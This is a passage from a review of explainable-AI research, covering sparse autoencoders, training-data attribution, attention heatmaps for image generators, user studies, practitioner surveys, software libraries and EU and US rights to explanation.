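A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites the model's internal values at one point, a list of numbers h, as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is the direction for one feature, z says how strongly each feature is active, b is a fixed offset, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on active features:

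loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

Ω measures how much of the dictionary z uses, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose h is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct h exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. The penalty favours the second option, which uses only one feature. Researchers then name the feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, often with the help of another language model.

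To test what a feature does, they change its strength from z to z′ and continue the model's computation from:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This formula alters the original values instead of replacing them with the reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that if the values were replaced, errors in the reconstruction could cause part of the effect.

### Successes and failures of sparse autoencoders

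In the best-known success, Anthropic researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. One feature was active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers increased that feature's activation, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. The experiment showed that researchers could find a recognisable concept in a large commercial model and use it to change the model's behaviour.

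Features can also be useful for practical tasks. One method in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey of 138 studies removes the features that indicate a text's language. This improves searches across languages, because the search system then treats French and English documents on the same subject as more similar.

In 2025, researchers began to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler tools, and the results were much less favourable. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested methods for detecting concepts in two of Google's Gemma models and for steering the models towards them. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. For steering, simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that edited internal values. For detection, it was better to take the average internal values for texts with the concept and subtract the average for texts without it.

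Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal values, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. Because of these results, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

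A third comparison concerns the language a model answers in. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that editing a Llama model's internal values directly scored 84.5 on a combined measure of answering in the right language and answering relevantly, while the same procedure with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions edited different layers of the network, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

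Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Classifiers based on sparse autoencoders looked good in one study because it compared them with classifiers that read only the internal values for the last word. Much of the apparent advantage disappeared when another study added a stronger alternative that drew on all the words. What the method is used for also matters, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal one that nobody was looking for. The negative results of 2025 mostly concern known concepts, so they are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors or controls, but weaker evidence against using them for exploration.

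Exploring a model with sparse autoencoders can also give misleading results. In an artificial test with 128 known features, one common type of sparse autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. With a real language model, nobody knows the correct number to allow. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and in several settings the features scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as those from trained models. A feature with a convincing name may therefore reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model learned. The parameter-randomisation check exposed the same weakness in some heatmaps.

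### Tracing an output to training data

Another way to explain an output is to look for the training examples that made it more likely. OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, finds exact matches with an answer in several trillion words of training text within seconds. This can reveal copying, but only for models whose developers have published their training data. An exact match does not show that the passage caused the answer, because common phrases have many sources.

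Other methods estimate influence from the training process. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. If the same push also makes a given output more likely, the example gets a positive score. The method TracIn adds up this overlap across versions of the model saved during training:

influence of z on z′ = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output to explain, wₜ are the weights at time t, ηₜ is the training step size, and ∇ℓ lists how the model's error on an example changes with each weight. If the lists for z and z′ at one saved version of the model are (2, 1) and (1, 3) and the step size is 0.1, that version contributes 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 3) = 0.5.

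In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied a related technique, influence functions, to language models with up to 52 billion weights. For the smaller models, the most influential training passages tended to share words with the output, while for the larger ones they were more often related in theme. A passage in which the key phrases appeared in reverse order had almost no influence, even though it contained the same information. The influence scores are estimates. Checking them directly would require retraining the model without a passage to see what changed, which is far too expensive for a model of that size.

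Data attribution is the main topic of only 2% of the conference papers that *Position* labelled, but it is the main topic of 16 of the 81 studies of diffusion models (20%). Arguments over whether image generators memorise and reproduce their training pictures may be one reason for the difference. The two samples used different categories, but a gap this wide suggests that a general search for XAI gives a poor picture of how researchers explain image generators.

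### Linking words to parts of a picture

When someone asks an image generator for "a red hat" and gets a red wall behind a grey hat, they may want to know which parts of the picture each word affected. Many text-to-image models contain a component called cross-attention, which passes information from the prompt to the picture. At each step, the model compares every patch of the unfinished picture with every word and turns the results into shares:

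attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q holds a list of numbers for each patch, K holds one for each word, and d is the length of each list. If the scaled scores for one patch are 0 for "a", 1 for "red" and 2 for "hat", the softmax formula turns them into shares of 9%, 24% and 67%, so "hat" has the most weight in that patch.

In 2022, Tang and colleagues used these shares to make a heatmap for each word, a method they named DAAM. They added up a word's shares over all the steps and layers, then enlarged the result to cover the picture. They tested the method by comparing the heatmaps for nouns with the outlines of the objects in the pictures, and by asking people to rate the heatmaps for other kinds of word. They found that descriptive adjectives affected too much of the picture, which is consistent with the familiar fault of a colour meant for one object spreading to others.

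Comparing a heatmap with an object's outline has the same weakness as the pointing game, and does not show that the word produced the object. A stricter test would remove the word from the prompt, keep the starting noise the same, and check whether the picture changed in the area the heatmap highlighted.

In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and Bizeul (2025) built an image generator with B-cos layers, which let a researcher rewrite the network's computation for a given input as a single weighted sum. The weights show how each word of the prompt influenced each region of the image. The method requires a new model, so it cannot explain images made by existing generators.

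Researchers have also adapted sparse autoencoders from language models. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) used them to find and adjust features in FLUX, a large image generator. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi used them to study when a picture takes shape. They could predict the final scene's layout surprisingly well from the active features before the model had finished its first step. Editing features early in the process changed the layout, in the middle the style, and near the end only fine texture, a sequence that a heatmap adding up all the steps cannot show.

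Research on image generators is substantial but hard to combine. According to *DreamReader* (2026), existing methods are fragmented and tied to particular architectures. Many studies explain only one of an image generator's three parts: the text encoder, the component that removes noise over many steps, or the decoder that produces the final pixels.

Explainable AI research seems to have neglected video generators more than image generators. Lakhani and colleagues reviewed 81 studies, of which 73 concern image generation and the other eight are in areas such as robotics, audio and neuroscience. They give no separate total for video. Schneider's review also leaves video to other surveys in its technical background. Image methods such as DAAM would only partly transfer to video because a separate heatmap for each frame does not explain movement, which is also a problem with video classifiers.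 Video models have improved since the reviews ended in 2024 and early 2025, so there may be newer work that came too late for either to include.

### Models that combine types of data

The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* covers 55 publications from January 2020 to January 2024. Most of them deal with either vision and language together or language alone, and programming code is the least studied. The review includes work on language alone because it also covers generative models that take in and produce the same type of data. It puts multimodal and generative models in a single category, which makes up 69% of the sample, so the share for generative models alone is unknown.

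The other 31% are "multichannel" models, which process several versions of one input. One example classifies aerial scenes using both the picture and a description of it in terms of frequencies. Most readers would call that an image classifier. Classification is also the most common task in the whole sample, ahead of language tasks, regression and tasks that combine vision and language, so adding more types of data has not moved the research far from classifiers.

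An earlier review, *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion. It identifies visual question answering as the most popular task, citing 26 works on it but only nine on image captioning. Visual question answering can involve generating text, but several of the datasets listed in the review use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The review also counts an image classifier as multimodal if its label comes with a written explanation, because the input and the explanation are different types of data.

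Attention is the most common basis for explanations in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*. For a model that answers questions about photographs, an attention map can show which regions and words received weight, but often not how they worked together. For example, a model asked "Is the umbrella open?" might give weight to the umbrella but answer correctly only because most umbrellas in its training pictures were open. A map highlighting the umbrella and the word "open" would make the answer look well founded. Showing the model the same scene with a closed umbrella would be a better test.

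Both reviews show that by early 2024 researchers were studying how to explain multimodal models, mostly when the models gave short answers about images. Because the reviews ended before chatbots that accept pictures, speech and documents became everyday tools, they cannot show how well that research covers the long replies these chatbots now write.

### Missing work, or work under other names

Some authors say that explainable AI (XAI) research on generative models is missing. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) argues that the XAI literature lacks a systematic focus on large language models, and *Refining Visual Artifacts in Diffusion Models via Explainable AI-based Flaw Activation Maps* (2025) describes classification as the main use of XAI techniques. A keyword search by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka seems to confirm this. They found 1,963 publications from 2024 in Web of Science for "explainable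 artificial intelligence" and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability".

According to the same paper, the second number is too low because much of the early mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums, which citation databases do not list. University researchers who studied the internals of language models used other terms, and many did not know about the mechanistic work. When the two groups met, the academics complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods. A broader search does not solve the problem, because "mechanistic interpretability" also returns papers on the mechanisms of diseases.

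Counts that do not depend on one phrase are much higher. The survey of sparse autoencoders covers 138 studies, six times the Web of Science figure for all of mechanistic interpretability in 2024, though those studies span several years. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as in 2024. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents a system that uses AI to study neural networks, reports a collection of about 13,000 papers and blog posts relevant to mechanistic interpretability, selected from a much larger database. The collection may include a good deal of work on neighbouring subjects, so 13,000 is best read as an upper estimate.

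The claim that explainable AI research neglects language models is wrong if it refers to the amount of research. The claim is also wrong for image generators, where a search that used different terms and included preprints found 20 times as many studies. It remains plausible for video.

But this research often has a different aim from the explanations XAI reviews usually count. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, excludes "purely surface-level explanations" and methods that treat the model as a black box and vary its input. That rule would leave out LIME and most counterfactual explanations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether knowing how models work makes them safer, and judge methods partly by whether they help people predict and control a model's behaviour. They focus mainly on the model as a whole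 and treat scoring a single input as one of several neighbouring approaches.

A person who receives a wrong answer from a chatbot usually wants to know something specific, such as which sentence in a document caused the error. Research on prompt attribution and written reasoning addresses that need, but mechanistic work such as identifying 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small does not. Counting all the mechanistic papers as XAI research would correct the impression that nobody studies language models, but it would also exaggerate how many researchers are trying to explain a particular answer to the person who asked for it.

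## Users, practitioners, software and law

Research papers show which explanation methods researchers invent, but not how doctors, lenders and software developers use them or what the law requires. Evidence on those points comes from user studies, a small survey of practitioners, software libraries and legislation.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus and found 18,254 XAI papers, including preprints. Adding search terms that suggest human involvement reduced these to 253. The team read the 253 papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested explanations with people. The title's figure comes from dividing 128 by 18,254, which gives 0.7%.

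That percentage depends heavily on the second set of search terms. A title or abstract matched only if a word such as "human", "user" or "end-user" came just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "participants" or "user study", the usual name for this kind of research. A sentence such as "we interviewed twelve radiologists" would not match. The abstract of the LIME paper would not match either, because it mentions experiments "with human subjects", which puts "human" after "experiments". Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so 0.7% is a minimum.

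*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* suggests how much the filter missed. It found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, nearly two-thirds of the number Suh and colleagues found across all fields. The review screened abstracts from five databases for possible user studies of XAI, which left 1,346 papers, then excluded 967 that were not about healthcare. Of the 274 healthcare papers examined closely, 30% met all the review's conditions. If 30% of the 967 had met all the conditions except being about healthcare, there would be about 290 more studies, and the total would be around 2% of the 18,254 papers. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different databases and criteria.

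Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but other counts are higher. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of conference papers that introduced a new method, and the later count by a language model found them in 11%. Those samples come from leading conferences and leave out most applied work, so neither percentage describes the whole field. In every count, most XAI papers include no test with people, but the evidence for "fewer than 1%" is much weaker.

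Some papers do not need to test their explanations with people. Suh and colleagues give the example of scientists who use explanations to discover a principle that other experts can then check directly. But existing tests are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one.

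### User studies in healthcare

The healthcare review recorded data types and tasks, which Suh and colleagues did not. It was based on a May 2024 search and included only studies in which a real model made the predictions and people assessed the explanations.

| Data type | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tables | 35 |
| Images | 27 |
| Time series | 12 |
| Video | 8 |
| Graphs | 7 |
| Text | 4 |
| Audio | 1 |

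The numbers add up to more than 82 because some studies used several types of data. Eight of the 12 studies on time series also count under tables. These eight used raw patient records and showed users how a patient had changed over time, instead of reducing each record to a single moment. A reviewer who allowed only one label per study might have filed all eight under tables and reported only four studies on time series.

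The concentration is stronger for tasks. The review lists 92 uses of models for classification, 11 for regression and one for ranking, so classification makes up 88%. This is partly because the inclusion rules required a model that predicted something about health, disease or drugs. A system that drafts discharge letters would have had little chance of being included. The 88% therefore applies to research on medical prediction and does not measure how often hospitals use generative models.

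Of the 82 studies, 58 used feature importance, and 36 of those used no other form of explanation. SHAP was the most common method, with 17 studies, followed by Grad-CAM with seven. The same few methods thus dominate both the applied journal articles that Aria and colleagues mapped and the studies in which doctors try out explanations.

Research on explaining medical predictions mostly focuses on explaining them to professionals and rarely includes the patients they are about. Participants in 75 of the studies had formal medical knowledge, while only three studies examined how people with a particular condition responded to explanations. In 50 studies, the purpose was to support a decision, usually a clinician's.

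### What, why and who

Knowing that a model classifies tabular data reveals little about what its user is trying to do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) proposes describing each study by what people analyse, why they analyse it and who they are.

"What" covers the type of data, the number of variables, whether the model predicts a category or a quantity, and how clear-cut the case is. "Who" covers three kinds of expertise: in the subject, in data analysis and in AI. "Why" includes whether users already have a hypothesis to check or are exploring without one. It also separates three kinds of question, which the paper illustrates with hospitals:

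| Kind of question | Example | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Did this patient receive the treatment that the guidelines recommend? | Most of what matters |
| Prognostic | How will this patient respond to treatment? | Incomplete, and about the future |
| Inferential | Why has the hospital's performance fallen? | Incomplete, and about the present |

Suppose a cardiologist suspects that a patient will soon be back in hospital, and consults a model that takes twelve measurements and outputs yes or no. In this scheme, the cardiologist is an expert in medicine but perhaps not in statistics or AI, the question is prognostic, and the cardiologist already has a hypothesis to check. Now suppose a researcher pays people online to judge the same cases with the same model. These people have no medical training, no prior hypothesis and no responsibility for a patient, but a review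 that sorts papers by the model's task and data would give both studies the same labels.

Such differences may explain some contradictory findings. About nine of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche collected found automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation without enough thought. The four that did not find it had all tested experts on tasks from the experts' own work. Five of those that found it had paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a stranger would reoffend. This pattern is suggestive, but the studies are few and differ in other ways, and Ziadeh and Knoche looked for an explanation after seeing the results.

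Studies usually leave out the information needed to check this. Only one reported how many variables its users faced, and only one reported how clear-cut the cases were. Only twelve of the 41 papers in the review (which elsewhere gives the total as 37) tested the experts the system was meant for.

Ziadeh and Knoche also argue that experts rely less on explanations of single outputs, because they can judge a case from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. If so, the emphasis on local explanations in XAI research suits novices better than the doctors and lawyers whom researchers often name as users. But Ziadeh and Knoche cite only one study for this, and the cardiologist in the example would still have reason to ask why the model disagreed about one patient.

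### What practitioners use

Moshkovitz and colleagues, in *Position*, asked people with direct experience of explanation methods about a recent project. They excluded nine respondents who had used only models readable by design and report results for the remaining 34. Twenty-four of these worked in academia and six in industry, so the survey represents researchers who use these methods better than it represents companies.

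| Answer | Respondents | Share of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods used | | |
| Feature attribution | 24 | 70.6% |
| Concept-based explanations | 10 | 29.4% |
| Counterfactual explanations | 9 | 26.5% |
| Explanations from a language model | 8 | 23.5% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 4 | 11.8% |
| Reasons for choosing a method | | |
| Easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Popular | 16 | 47.1% |
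| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 | 29.4% |

Respondents could give several answers. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

Feature attribution is far more common here than in the recent conference papers the same team counted. The comparison is loose, since a project can use feature attribution without studying it. Still, concept-based explanations and mechanistic interpretability have no comparable lead among users, so researchers at the leading conferences seem to have moved on from feature attribution faster than the people applying their methods.

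The order of the reasons is less certain than the percentages make it look. Only eight more people cited ease of implementation than research backing, and the sample was not random. Among the nine respondents whom the team set aside, six cited research backing and five cited ease. The finding therefore applies to people who explain black boxes after training. Someone with no time to compare the 16 attribution techniques this small group mentioned may reasonably choose a popular one, taking its popularity as a sign that others have found its faults.

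But respondents often had no better way to choose. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not checked whether theirs were correct. Twenty-six still found the explanations significantly or moderately helpful. That figure may overstate how useful the explanations were, because people who had given up on XAI were less likely to answer, and a convincing explanation can feel helpful even when it is wrong.

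The survey had no questions about data types or the model's task, so it can show that feature attribution is common, but not whether respondents used it on tables of loan data, photographs or chatbots.

### What the software supports

Practitioners who want something easy to implement usually start with an open-source library. The original LIME package has separate tools for tables, text and images. The SHAP package became popular largely through a fast method for tree ensembles, which people mostly train on tables. It also handles images and text, and its documentation includes examples of translation and summarisation. By 2023, two broader toolkits, IBM's AI Explainability 360 and Salesforce's OmniXAI, each listed support for tables, images, text and time series, but not for audio, video or graphs.

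Support for generated text came later. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, began with attribution for a chosen output score and added dedicated tools for language models around the end of 2023. Inseq, a toolkit for explaining text generation, appeared the same year. Developers who want to score the words of a prompt therefore have plenty of software to choose from. There are also dedicated packages for time series, as Peter and colleagues found.

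A library can work on more data types than it lists. Some versions of SHAP work on any program that returns a number, so a developer can use them on a sound classifier even if the list does not mention audio. Software was a minor obstacle for the respondents in *Position*. Only four of the 34 complained that they could not find an easy ready-made implementation, compared with 15 who could not check the result.

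### Rights to an explanation in Europe and the United States

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk AI system and have legal or similarly significant effects. People who consider that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system", along with the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation using the system, such as a bank or an employer, must provide the explanation. The right applies to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes uses in employment, education, law enforcement and access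 to essential services.

The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but it did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

In practice the right may still be hard to use. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. They apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A bank could argue that until then none of its systems is legally high-risk, while a rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The wording is unclear on this point. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are also exempt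 from the Act unless their design later changes significantly, so some credit models could stay outside Article 86 for years.

The article does not mention feature scores, counterfactuals or any other technical method. SHAP values might help a bank identify the main elements of a refusal, but they cannot show what role the model played. To understand that role, the applicant needs to know whether a loan officer reviewed the score and could overrule it, and whether officers ever do.

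US law is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant an adverse-action notice, which must state the specific reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and a statement that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures when the lender relied on a credit report.

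The official commentary on Regulation B even describes how a lender can find the reasons when it uses a points-based score. One way is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. The lender then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. With invented numbers:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
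|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| Card balances | 12 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 3 |

The main reason is the short time in the job under the first comparison and the payment history under the second, and both are acceptable. This method is feature attribution with a choice of reference group. It was in regulatory guidance long before SHAP and has the same ambiguity as SHAP. It suits a score that is a sum of points. In a neural network or a tree ensemble, a factor has no fixed number of points, so the lender first needs something like SHAP to divide the score among the factors.

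Both laws give a right to an explanation only when an organisation has made a decision about a particular person. A chatbot's dangerous answer to a question about two medicines is not such a decision, so the person who asked has no right to an explanation under either law. The same is true of an illustrator who wonders why an image generator keeps producing the same face.

However, the European right can also apply to models that are not classifiers. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that generate content and recommendations as well as predictions and decisions. If an employer rejects an applicant based on a summary written by a language model, the applicant could have the same right to an explanation from the employer as someone rejected because of a numerical score.

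### Different duties for general-purpose models

The Act sets different duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties concern the model as a whole, and none requires a developer to explain an individual answer to the person who received it.

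Providers of generative systems must also mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The mark shows that a picture is synthetic but does not explain why it looks as it does.

The 2026 amendments cover a wider range of systems than many XAI reviews do. They list codes for describing which systems an inspection body is competent to assess, with separate codes for structured data, signals and audio, text, and images and video, and others for systems that learn from their environment and for generative AI. But the codes are for matching inspectors to systems, and they create no duty to explain anything.

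### Papers, tools and practice as a loop

The concentration in XAI research may be partly self-reinforcing. Researchers publish methods for classifiers, programmers put those methods into libraries, practitioners use what the libraries offer, and researchers then study what practitioners use. The evidence for each step differs.

The link from papers to tools is the clearest, since LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM all began as papers and are now standard software. There is also some direct evidence that tools shape practice: 18 of the 34 respondents in *Position* gave ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice. These reasons are self-reported, but they are better evidence than a match between popular tools and popular methods.

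The link from practice back to research is weaker. Papers at the leading conferences turned towards concepts and internal mechanisms, although the surveyed users stayed with feature attribution. The link seems stronger in applied journals, where researchers keep using SHAP and Grad-CAM on new diseases, crops and materials. Even there, practice and research are hard to separate, because most of the survey's respondents were academics and the user studies in healthcare are themselves research.

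All of this evidence is correlational. Each survey and review describes one period, and none follows the same researchers before and after a tool became available. The success of classifiers may explain the standard tests, and it could also have led to the papers, the software and the habits. Library release dates offer a test. If tools drive research, the number of papers explaining generated text should have risen faster after Captum and Inseq supported it than before, and faster than the number explaining video, which gained no comparable support. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because chatbots spread rapidly in the same years.

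### Research that follows decisions about people

A different view is that researchers concentrate on classifiers because they are used to make decisions about people. People need an explanation for a refused loan or a suspected tumour more urgently than for a film recommendation or an amusing picture. The European and American laws fit this view, as does the healthcare review, in which most studies concern decision support. If this view is right, the focus on classifiers is sensible, and it would be misleading to count every task as equally important.

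This view has several problems as a history of the field. US lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, decades before the surge in XAI research. Loan decisions mostly use tabular data, but images were the most common data type at the conferences. Finance and the courts, where the legal and moral demand is strong, were rare in the sample of Islam and colleagues. Only three of the 34 respondents in *Position* named regulatory compliance as a goal, and more of them wrote explanations for machine-learning specialists (21) than for non-experts (10).

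The view works better as a justification for the concentration than as an explanation of how it arose. Researchers may have chosen image classifiers because the datasets were convenient and still have produced methods that hospitals need. Whether the methods meet that need depends on the people affected, and the three healthcare studies that tested explanations on people with the condition are too few to tell. The justification also weakens as organisations use language models to screen job applicants or summarise case files, because decisions about people then depend on generated text.
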